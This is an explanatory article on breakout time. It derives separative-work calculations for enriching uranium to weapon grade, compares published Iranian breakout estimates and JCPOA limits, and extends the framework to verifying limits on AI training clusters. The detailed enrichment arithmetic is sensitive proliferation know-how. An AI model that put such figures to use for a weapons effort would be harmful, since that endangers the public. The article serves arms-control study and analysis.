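# Breakout time for uranium enrichment and for turning civilian AI clusters to frontier training

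## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a state would need to reach a forbidden result if it decided today to break the limits it had accepted, using only facilities and stocks that outsiders already know about. Analysts have applied the idea mostly to Iran, where the forbidden result was enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In 2015 negotiators designed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear programme, to keep that estimate at about a year. Researchers who study international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar question about how fast the operator of a large commercial AI data centre could turn it to training a model that an agreement forbids.

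Breakout time comes up in both fields because the permitted and forbidden activities use the same machines. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a guide to a dataset of large computing sites, covers chips that can likewise train new AI models, run finished ones or do other scientific computing. Banning the machines would also end their permitted use. An agreement can instead leave them in place and limit how their owners use them, but it then depends on other states noticing in time if the owners stop complying.

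The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that every country has a breakout time, because the estimate covers technical capacity and not intent. A short breakout time is therefore no evidence that a country plans to break out. Between 2019 and mid-2020, Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six, but the US State Department found no Iranian decision to build a weapon during that period.

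### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that drives both reactors and bombs. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by mass. Uranium-238 is only about one percent heavier, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025).

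Operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which they can process as a gas, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at high speed. The heavier molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre. A single centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so operators pipe many of them together into a cascade. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*, the slightly enriched stream goes forward to the next centrifuge and the depleted stream goes back to the previous one. The depleted uranium left at the end is called tails. Engineers measure the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU) and rate each centrifuge in SWU per year.

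Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors burn fuel at 3 to 5 percent. Highly enriched uranium contains 20 percent or more, and weapon-grade uranium about 90 percent. These are labels on a continuous scale, and a plant that can reach 5 percent can enrich uranium further by sending its product through more cascades.

### The significant quantity

How much uranium a bomb needs depends on its design, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans around a fixed figure called the significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility that someone could make a bomb can't be ruled out. The significant quantity is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235, which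 needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

The 25 kg refers to contained uranium-235, so the total mass of uranium depends on the enrichment level. At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 25 / 0.90 ≈ 28 kg of uranium. At 60 percent the total is about 42 kg, and at 20 percent it is 125 kg. Accounts that equate one bomb with "25 kg of highly enriched uranium" are slightly imprecise, since 25 kg at 90 percent contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. Readers also need to know whether a stockpile figure counts only the uranium or the whole compound, since 28 kg of uranium weighs about 41 kg as UF6.

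A bomb could also be made with less than the significant quantity. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common reading of it as a minimum, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute adds that a design with large amounts of high explosive, which compresses the core harder, can work with somewhat less than 25 kg of uranium-235. A first-time builder would need extra metal, because casting and machining waste some of it. Moore attributes the IAEA's reluctance to change its values partly to its budget. The agency uses them to decide how often to inspect, and is chronically short of money, while halving the plutonium figure would require roughly twice as many inspections. The 25 kg figure is best read as a convention that makes estimates comparable.

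### Work, rate and the time to respond

In its general form the calculation has three inputs:

$$T = P + \frac{W}{r}$$

Here T is the breakout time, P is the preparation needed before the forbidden work can start, W is the work still needed to reach the forbidden result, and r is the rate at which the available machines do that work. For uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time depends mainly on enrichment capacity, which sets r, and on the size and enrichment level of the stock on hand, which set W.

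Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, worked through the Iranian case in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 deal. Producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, each producing roughly 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 of a year, and Heinonen put the breakout time at six to seven months. But Iran also held tonnes of UF6 already enriched to 3.5 percent. Starting from that stock, the same centrifuges would have needed only three months, because much of the enrichment work was already done. The longer estimate is W divided by r, with P equal to zero, so it assumes that enrichment toward weapon grade starts on the day of the decision.

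Analysts who disagree about a breakout time usually disagree about one of these inputs. The Arms Control Association lists several sources of variation. The time Iran would need to reconfigure its centrifuges for higher enrichment is part of P, breakages and newly installed machines change r, and an allowance for wasted material raises W. Estimating these inputs reliably requires inspectors who can count machines and weigh stocks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the US-Israeli airstrikes of June 2025, and the Congressional Research Service now calls the status of the programme unclear, so outsiders can no longer estimate these inputs as confidently as they could in 2015.

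Even a precise T means little alone. Six months is ample if other states would notice a violation within days and could stop it within weeks, and useless if noticing takes seven months. Henderson's definition for the Washington Institute has this comparison built in: in the technical sense, a state breaks out when it presents its nuclear capability as a fait accompli, before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. Write D for the detection latency, the time from the start of a violation until the verifier has evidence strong enough to raise an alarm. Write R for the time that governments then need to assess the evidence, decide and act with effect. A response can work only if

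$$D + R < T$$

The time available for all of this, counted from the start of the violation, is the response window.

Heinonen's estimates for the Washington Institute show how much the time left for R depends on D. If Iran made no attempt at concealment, the IAEA would detect a violation within about two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran concealed its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, traces of material that laboratories analyse for signs of higher enrichment. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least one more. The total of at least three months matches the three-month breakout time that Heinonen calculated for Iran with its 3.5 percent stock. The IAEA would then detect the violation at about the time the uranium was ready, leaving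 no time for R.

### Bomb material, usable weapon, secret site

Breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb. Public debate often confuses it with the time needed to build a usable weapon, or the time needed to do either at secret sites.

To turn 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium in gas form into a usable weapon, a state must convert the gas to metal, machine the metal into a core, assemble the core with explosives and a detonation system, and in most scenarios fit the result onto a missile. When the JCPOA negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran would need about a year for these steps and could do them while producing the uranium. The time to a weapon was therefore the longer of the two periods, not their sum.

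The estimates for material and for a weapon then diverged. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time to produce enough material for one bomb at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure excluded the remaining steps to a bomb, which a State Department official had said in 2022 would take about a year and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said in 2023 would take "several months". The estimate for material had therefore shrunk about fiftyfold, while the estimate for a weapon had shrunk much less, if at all.

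There is still a good case for watching the material, because enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas a state can more easily hide work on explosives and metal parts, and might finish it years in advance. The IAEA plans for that possibility by allowing one to three weeks for turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components, assuming the state already has the facilities, a tested process and the non-nuclear parts. A state that has all three would have a weapon within weeks of getting the material, but for other states the US estimates of several months to a year are the better guide.

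The calculation does not cover sneakout, the secret-site route. Gary Samore of Brandeis University uses "breakout" only for a dash at Iran's declared enrichment plants and treats sneakout as a separate scenario. Sneakout changes both terms of the formula. P now includes building and equipping a hidden plant, which can take years, but that time offers no protection if the work goes unseen. Heinonen also described a mixed route, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and carry it to a smaller hidden one for the final enrichment.

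Secret facilities have historically been the more common route to a bomb. None of the earlier cases reviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2014) involved a brazen attempt to divert declared material under inspection. When outsiders exposed Iran's programme in August 2002, Iran was operating one secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including the underground plant at Natanz. In 2006 it resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom for another. US intelligence agencies also judged secret facilities the likelier path to an Iranian bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Negotiators concentrated on the less likely path, the use of declared facilities, partly because they could calculate how long it would take. The Congressional Research Service describes breakout time as an unclassified but incomplete proxy for Iran's capabilities during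 the talks.

### AI chips, clusters and training runs

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both run on AI chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress, distinguishes GPUs from ordinary processors by their ability to do many calculations at once. A cluster is a large group of AI chips on one site. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires thousands of chips to exchange data continuously, so the network between the chips matters as well as their number.

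The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and a training run's size is usually measured in total FLOP. The unit of rate is FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses the capacity of any cluster in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip at 16-bit precision, 989 trillion (about 10^15) FLOP per second. Epoch AI put the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and the training of xAI's model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At its theoretical maximum speed, the data centre could do that much training in a little over eight days. A real run would take longer, because none reaches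 a cluster's theoretical maximum.

That division is W over r again, and the other inputs carry over as well.

| | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden result | One significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium | A finished training run above an agreed size |
| Preparation (P) | Reconfiguring cascades | Moving customers' work off the chips; readying data and software |
| Remaining work (W) | SWU needed from the present stock | FLOP still to perform |
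| Rate (r) | SWU per year | FLOP per second actually sustained |

The comparison is imperfect. A plant that makes reactor fuel builds up a stock that shortens the time needed to enrich uranium to 90 percent later. Answering customers' questions does not shorten a forbidden training run unless the operator saves the answers as training data. Permitted training can shorten it, because an already trained model can be the starting point for more training. Model weights would be the AI equivalent of a uranium stockpile, but an operator can copy them, and they have no mass for inspectors to measure.

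No treaty yet limits AI training, so the AI side of the comparison concerns clusters that would be declared under proposed agreements. Their owners would report each site's location, size and permitted use to a verifier. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin by determining whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, also assumes that serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research all use the same pool of chips. In that model the pool keeps growing during the pause, so r rises and the response window shrinks even if both sides comply. In Gan's illustrative example, a country six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than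 six months if it started two years later.

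## How the time to one bomb's worth of uranium is calculated

For uranium, the remaining work W depends on how much product a state wants, how enriched its starting material is, and how much uranium-235 it is willing to leave in the tails. Two conservation equations and a formula from the 1940s give W in SWU, and dividing W by the plant's capacity gives the time. The physics is undisputed, but analysts who applied it to the same Iranian plants before the 2015 deal published estimates ranging from about one month to 18 months because they chose different inputs.

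### The mass balance

An enrichment plant takes in feed and puts out product and tails. Write m for the mass of uranium in each stream and x for the fraction of it that is uranium-235, with subscripts f, p and t for feed, product and tails. If the plant loses nothing, the streams must balance both for all the uranium and for uranium-235 alone, as a class note, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), sets out:

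$$m_f = m_p + m_t$$

$$m_f x_f = m_p x_p + m_t x_t$$

Together they give the feed needed per kilogram of product:

$$\frac{m_f}{m_p} = \frac{x_p - x_t}{x_f - x_t}$$

To make one significant quantity, the plant must produce 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, each kilogram of product takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg of natural uranium, so the state needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium.

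Operators choose the tails level based on prices. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives the usual range as 0.2 to 0.4 percent. When uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive, operators leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which uses more feed but less enrichment work. A state racing for one bomb may have plenty of uranium but little time, and then it also has reason to accept richer tails to reduce the work.

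### Separative work

Separative work measures how hard a separation is. The feed requirement doesn't measure this, and neither does the rise in concentration that a machine achieves, because that rise depends on the gas going in. A centrifuge filled with pure uranium-238 achieves no enrichment, though it spins exactly as before. According to *Separation Theory*, by Barzashka and Oelrich, the physicist Paul Dirac treated this problem in 1941 by giving each kilogram of uranium a value V(x) that depends only on its uranium-235 concentration, x. Separative work is the total value of the uranium leaving the machine minus the total value of the uranium that entered it. V must be defined so that a given machine does the same separative work whatever its feed.

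That requirement determines V. Suppose a machine splits 1 kg of feed at concentration x into a slightly richer fraction θ and a slightly poorer remainder, and let Δ be the difference in concentration between the two. For small Δ, the gain in value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta(1-\theta)\,\Delta^2\,V''(x)$$

where V'' is the second derivative of V. In a centrifuge, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher in the richer stream than in the poorer one by a nearly fixed factor, 1 + ε. This makes Δ roughly εx(1 − x), so the gain becomes

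$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta(1-\theta)\,\varepsilon^2 \cdot x^2(1-x)^2\,V''(x)$$

The concentration drops out only if V''(x) = 1/[x²(1 − x)²]. Setting V and its slope to zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes then gives

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

and the separative work for a whole plant is

$$W = m_p V(x_p) + m_t V(x_t) - m_f V(x_f)$$

V has no unit, so W is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. In an ideal cascade, W is also proportional to the total flow of material between the machines, as MIT notes, and therefore to the energy and equipment required.

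V is large for both nearly pure uranium-238 and nearly pure uranium-235. It is 1.76 for uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, 4.87 for natural uranium and 5.77 for tails at 0.3 percent. A plant therefore does work to deplete its tails as well as to enrich its product.

### Three worked examples

Starting from natural uranium with 0.3 percent tails, each kilogram of 90 percent product requires 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The work per kilogram is

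$$1.76 + 217.25(5.771) - 218.25(4.869) \approx 193 \text{ SWU}$$

Multiplying the SWU needed per kilogram by 27.8 kg gives about 5,360 SWU for one significant quantity, the same figure Barzashka and Oelrich report. The plant discards 42 percent of the uranium-235 in its feed.

Now suppose that the state already holds low-enriched uranium at 3.67 percent and runs its plant with 0.7 percent tails. The feed ratio falls to 30.07 and the work per kilogram to

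$$1.76 + 29.07(4.885) - 30.07(3.028) \approx 52.7 \text{ SWU}$$

or about 1,465 SWU in total. From 60 percent uranium with 20 percent tails, the feed ratio is only 1.75, and the work is

$$1.76 + 0.75(0.832) - 1.75(0.081) \approx 2.24 \text{ SWU}$$

per kilogram, or about 62 SWU in total.

The table includes the time each job would take at 9,000 SWU a year, the capacity of 9,000 centrifuges that each do 1 SWU a year. It also gives the feed as a mass of UF6, which is 67.6 percent uranium by mass, because inspectors usually report the UF6 figure.

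| Starting material | Tails | Feed, kg of uranium | Feed, kg of UF6 | Work, SWU | Time at 9,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 | 8,970 | 5,360 | 7.1 months |
| 3.67% | 0.7% | 835 | 1,235 | 1,465 | 2.0 months |
| 60% | 20% | 49 | 72 | 62 | 2.5 days |

The tails in the lower two rows need not be wasted. Tails at 0.7 percent are practically natural uranium and can be reused as ordinary feed, and tails at 20 percent can return to an earlier enrichment step. The 60 percent case did not apply to Iran in 2015, because Iran began enriching to that level only in April 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that one cascade of 175 newer IR-6 centrifuges could take 60 percent uranium to one bomb's worth in 25 days, which is consistent with the 62 SWU if each machine does about 5 SWU a year.

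### Why most of the work comes early

Most of the effort in enriching uranium to 90 percent goes into getting from 0.7 to 3.67 percent. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, explains this by counting atoms. It starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235. To reach 3.5 percent, the plant must remove 800 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 200 atoms in total. To reach 20 percent, it removes another 165, leaving 35. Removing 27 more leaves 8 atoms, 7 of which are uranium-235, which is close to 90 percent.

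The count leaves out the uranium-235 that ends up in the tails, but the full formula gives similar results. If the tails stay at 0.3 percent, a plant making 90 percent enriched uranium has done 64 percent of the work when it reaches 3.67 percent enrichment, 90 percent of the work at 20 percent enrichment, and 98 percent at 60 percent enrichment. Holdren, who uses 93 percent enrichment as the goal, finds that 71 percent of the work is done at 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 60 percent enrichment.

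A stock of reactor-grade uranium is therefore stored work, as *Setting a Goal for Iran Talks* (Kemp, 2013) puts it. In August 2013 Iran held 5,576 kg of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent. The formula shows that producing this stock from natural uranium, at 0.3 percent tails, takes about 24,000 SWU. Kemp put the capacity of the centrifuges then running at Natanz, Iran's main plant, at 8,500 SWU a year, so the stock represented nearly three years of their output.

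Because of the same effect, a modest civilian plant could make enough weapon-grade uranium for many bombs a year. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just big enough to fuel one 1,000-megawatt reactor, with a capacity of about 109,000 SWU a year. It could make enough for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or 52 from its own 3.3 percent enriched fuel. If the operator left 1.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3 percent, the plant could make enough for 85 bombs a year from that fuel.

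### Iran's breakout time before the deal

Most of Iran's machines were IR-1s, a first-generation model. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gives their average output as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. His estimate of six to seven months from natural uranium assumes that each of the 9,000 machines in operation produced 1 SWU a year. At 0.75 SWU each, the plant would produce 6,750 SWU a year and need nine and a half months to supply the 5,360 SWU in the table.

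Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium affected the time much more than the machine rating did. Starting from 3.67 percent uranium, one bomb's worth would require 1,465 SWU, which would take the same machines 2.0 months at the upper rating and 2.6 months at the lower one. Heinonen's own figure, starting from 3.5 percent uranium, was three months. Iran had more than enough feed, since it held 7.5 to 8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as UF6, about six times what one bomb required at 0.7 percent tails.

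Another 9,000 or so IR-1s were installed but idle. With all 18,000 running, Heinonen estimated breakout time at about three months from natural uranium and four to six weeks from the stock. He said that using Iran's 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges, rated at 5 SWU each, would cut these times by a third. The saving calculated from his own ratings is smaller, at 22 to 27 percent.

Official estimates were close to the calculation from low-enriched uranium. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that Iran needed about two months. In June 2015, *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) gave two or three months. The Arms Control Association gives the same range for 2013, when Iran also held about 200 kg of 20 percent enriched gas and an interim agreement had not yet frozen parts of the programme. The Institute for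 Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had estimated only 1.0 to 1.6 months for that period.

### Why published estimates differ

Three further sources show how much the inputs can change the result. *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* (Albright and Stricker) analyses a quasi-official Iranian estimate in detail. *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015) presents a calculation done for the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons programmes. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) looks back at the period before the deal, using a method based on computer simulations.

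| Source | IR-1 centrifuges | Starting material | Weapon-grade uranium per bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian study, in Albright and Stricker | 9,000 | Natural | 25 kg | At least 18 months |
| Washington Institute | 9,000 | Natural | 27 kg | 6–7 months |
| Lincy and Milhollin | 9,000 | Natural | 20 kg | 6.8 months |
| Washington Institute | 9,000 | 3.5% | 27 kg | 3 months |
| Lincy and Milhollin | 9,000 | 3.5% | 20 kg | 1.6 months |
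| Albright and Burkhard | Over 18,000 | 3.5% | 25 kg | 2.2 months |
| Washington Institute | 18,000 | 3.5% | 27 kg | 4–6 weeks |

The Iranian study is the outlier, and Albright and Stricker work through it input by input. It rated 9,000 IR-1s at 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year and estimated the work needed starting from natural uranium at 6,000 SWU. It then raised that to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiencies that the machine ratings already included. Without this double count, the time falls to between 6.7 and 10.5 months. Starting from 3.5 percent uranium cuts it to about a third of that, 2.2 to 3.5 months. Including the idle centrifuges halves it to 1.1 to 1.8 months, and some weeks of repiping bring the total to two or three months. The halving is the least certain of these corrections, because it assumes the idle machines would start quickly and run as well as the others.

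**Machine output.** A centrifuge's nominal output is the most its design could achieve, while its actual output is inferred from inspectors' records. Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010) lists 33 published estimates for the IR-1 centrifuge. One from March 2003 put the actual output at 7 to 15 SWU a year. By the end of 2009, after inspectors had reported nearly three years of production data, most estimates of actual output were below 1 SWU, while nominal figures remained at 2 to 3. The choice of figure can more than double the calculated time. With 9,000 machines, producing 5,360 SWU would take under four months at 2 SWU a year per machine, but about nine months at 0.8 SWU.

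Measured output per centrifuge also varied over time. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) divided the plant's production by the number of centrifuges in use. The average rose from 0.43 SWU a year in spring 2008 to a peak of 0.99 in August 2010, then fell to 0.74 a year later. They suggest several causes for the decline, including ageing machines, faulty manufacture and lasting damage from Stuxnet, malware that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant. Their averages slightly understate what the centrifuges could do, because about a tenth of the separative work ended up in dump tanks, which collect gas from failing cascades.

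The US and Iranian governments also rated the IR-1 differently. According to Heinonen and Henderson, Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine and Tehran 0.66, which makes Iran's estimate of its own breakout time roughly 50% longer. Washington had some physical evidence, since the United States reportedly ran a test cascade of IR-1s. Ratings are also hard to compare because some sources measure separative work by the mass of uranium and others by the mass of UF6. In 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson took this to mean UF6 and converted it to 1.3 SWU of uranium. That is well above any average that Albright and Walrond measured, so it is doubtful as an average for a whole plant.

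All of these measurements come from making low-enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* warns that the average output of newer models can drop when they make highly enriched uranium. If IR-1s behave the same way, their measured output at 3.5 percent enrichment overstates what they would produce in a breakout.

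Richer tails reduce the work but require more feed. From natural uranium, raising the tails from 0.3 to 0.4 percent cuts the work for one significant quantity from 5,360 to about 4,730 SWU but raises the feed from 6,060 to 8,000 kg. Tails must be poorer than the feed, so an operator who starts from low-enriched uranium can leave much richer tails. With 3.67 percent feed and 0.4 percent tails, each kilogram of product takes 63 SWU, according to Henderson's figures for the Washington Institute, which come from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a set of deliberately rough calculations, uses 1.5 percent tails and gets about 40 SWU. The feed per kilogram of product rises from 27 to 41 kg.

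The choice affects even the short last step from 60 percent. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, calculate that making 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes 96 SWU, while the worked example takes only 62 SWU to make 27.8 kg. Their figure is higher because they set the tails at 1 percent instead of 20 and assume the feed is 54 percent enriched. They use 54 percent because inspectors describe the stock only as "up to" 60.

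**Amount per bomb.** Enrichment work is proportional to the mass of product, so the calculated time is proportional to the amount assumed per bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security uses 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, a tenth less than a full significant quantity. Lincy and Milhollin use 20 kg, enough for a 16 kg core, as in an Iraqi design from the 1980s, after a fifth of the material is lost in processing. They also cite experts who think 7 kg could be enough for a moderately skilled builder who accepts a smaller explosion. Holdren estimates that a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needs roughly 50 kg.

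Many simple estimates leave out the time needed to prepare the cascades. The Iranian study allowed at least six months for repiping them. Albright and Stricker call this far too long and estimate that it would take weeks, noting that Iranian officials had talked of reconnecting cascades in about a day. They add that information Iran had received from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, showed that it could reach weapon grade without repiping. New cascades need more time because operators must first run them for a while without withdrawing product.

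### Simulation and simple arithmetic

Lincy and Milhollin apply the formula unchanged. With 3.5 percent feed and 1 percent tails, producing 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes 955 SWU and 1,053 kg of UF6. At 0.79 SWU a year each, 9,000 IR-1s produce 592 SWU a month, so the enrichment takes 1.6 months. Recomputing from their stated inputs gives the same SWU and UF6 figures. The method's main advantage is that anyone can check the result or change an assumption.

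The formula's weakness is that it describes an ideal cascade, in which gas streams mix only when they have the same concentration, so mixing never undoes earlier separation. Iran's cascades were not ideal because they had fixed numbers of machines in layouts meant for low-enriched uranium, and some of those machines regularly broke. Iran also would not enrich natural uranium to weapon grade in a single pass. Khan's process, which Iran acquired, has four steps: natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, then to 60, and finally to weapon grade.

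The Institute for Science and International Security and engineers at the University of Virginia spent several years simulating how Iran's actual cascades would perform in this process. In 2019 the Institute turned the results into a calculator that starts from the ideal formula and corrects for the extra steps and the losses. Albright and Burkhard argue that without these corrections, the formula gives unrealistically short times for a small, inefficient programme like Iran's.

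With Lincy and Milhollin's tails and machine rating, the simple method gives 1.0 month for 18,000 centrifuges to make the Institute's 25 kg. The Institute, which applies the corrections, gets 2.2 months. The simple method also gives 2.2 months for 9,000 centrifuges to make a full significant quantity of 27.8 kg. Estimates of breakout time before the deal therefore agreed on about two or three months partly by coincidence, because some analysts left out the idle machines and others included them but allowed for heavy losses.

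The two groups later worked from the same inspection data, for February 2020. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* found that 6,104 IR-1s would need at least 2.3 months to make 20 kg, which scales up to 2.9 months for 25 kg. Albright and Burkhard's range was 3.1 to 4.6 months, even though they assumed Iran could bring stored centrifuges back into use during the breakout. Their central estimate of 3.8 months averages the two ends of that range, but the upper end includes about two-thirds of a month of set-up and the lower end includes none. Including set-up raises the lower end to 3.5 months.

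The range is wide mainly because inspectors had not reported the exact enrichment of Iran's stock, which determined how many steps Iran would need. With enough low-enriched uranium, Iran could skip the step from natural uranium to 3.5 percent and use a three-step process. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium this way takes about 1,250 kg of UF6 at 3.5 percent or 900 kg at 4.5 percent. Iran had 1,113 kg of suitable material, which was enough if it was enriched to 4.5 percent. If it was enriched to only 3.5 percent, Iran would have had to make part of the weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium in four steps.

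Crossing what news reports called a "key threshold" would have changed little in 2020. At 3.5 percent, the Institute's estimate is 4.6 months with the actual stock and 3.5 months with a sufficient one, but only the first figure includes set-up. Without set-up, the actual stock would have taken about 3.9 months, so a sufficient one would have saved less than two weeks, because Iran was only 137 kg short. Having a substantial stock at all saves much more time, because a kilogram of product takes roughly four times as much work to make from natural uranium as from reactor fuel.

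Neither method gives a strict minimum time. In late 2015 Iran held 8,306 kg of low-enriched UF6, several times what Lincy and Milhollin's calculation uses, so it could have left more uranium-235 in the tails. At 2 percent tails, the formula gives about 725 SWU instead of 955, which reduces Lincy and Milhollin's estimate from 1.6 months to 1.2. Kemp presents charts by Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland that do adjust the tails to the available stock. The charts leave out machine crashes, cascade losses and the time to adjust the piping. Kemp acknowledges that all of these would lengthen a breakout but defends starting from "the most efficient credible case".

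That is the cautious choice for deciding how quickly inspectors must notice a violation, because an estimate that is too long could leave governments with no time to respond. But it can also lead negotiators to set a stricter limit on centrifuges than necessary. If real losses double the time, a plant could have nearly twice as many machines and still need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

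## Why the Iran deal aimed for one year

The US negotiators fixed the breakout time at one year and looked for combinations of centrifuges and uranium that would produce it. Their instructions were to reach one year and hold it for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The author compares the inputs to sliders, because Iran could keep more uranium with the same breakout time if it ran fewer centrifuges. In a March 2015 briefing, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015), a US official called breakout time a "fundamental redline" and explained that negotiators had to offset any concession somewhere else. The six powers negotiating with Iran (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and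 China) each ran their own model and kept it from the others, but the official described their results as "remarkably similar".

The target for Iran's breakout time rose during the talks. In April 2014 the press reported a goal of 6 to 12 months. John Kerry would not confirm it, but told senators that even that range would be a significant improvement on two months, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014). By February 2015 an official quoted in *Background Briefing* (2015) was promising a breakout time of one year for a "double-digit number of years". In an April 2015 fact sheet, the White House promised at least one year for at least ten years.

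### The limits and the sum

The table lists the main enrichment limits in EEAS's *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service. The last column relates each limit to the preparation P, the work W and the rate r.

| Limit | Years | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1s enriching at Natanz, in their existing cascade layout | 10 | Lowers r; any repiping adds to P |
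| Excess centrifuges and pipework in monitored storage | 15 | Slows any rise in r |
| At most 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 | Raises W |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 | Raises W |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow, the plant in the mountain near Qom | 15 | Lowers r |
| Only small-scale tests of newer centrifuges | 10 | Delays a rise in r |

Suppose that Iran complies fully and then decides to break out. Its 300 kg of UF6 contains 202.8 kg of uranium. With 0.7 percent tails, each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes 30.07 kg of this feed and 52.7 SWU, so the stock yields 6.74 kg. That is about a quarter of a significant quantity, for only 355 SWU. Iran would have to make the other 21.04 kg from natural uranium, at 193 SWU per kilogram:

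$$W = 6.74(52.7) + 21.04(193) \approx 4{,}400 \text{ SWU}$$

If each IR-1 centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, the low end of the US rating, 5,060 of them do 4,554 SWU a year. The breakout time is then 0.97 years, or 11.6 months.

Lincy and Milhollin also estimate one year for 5,060 centrifuges, but they assume a smaller bomb and lower output per centrifuge, and they leave out the uranium stock the deal allowed Iran to keep. Including that stock would cut their estimate to about nine months.

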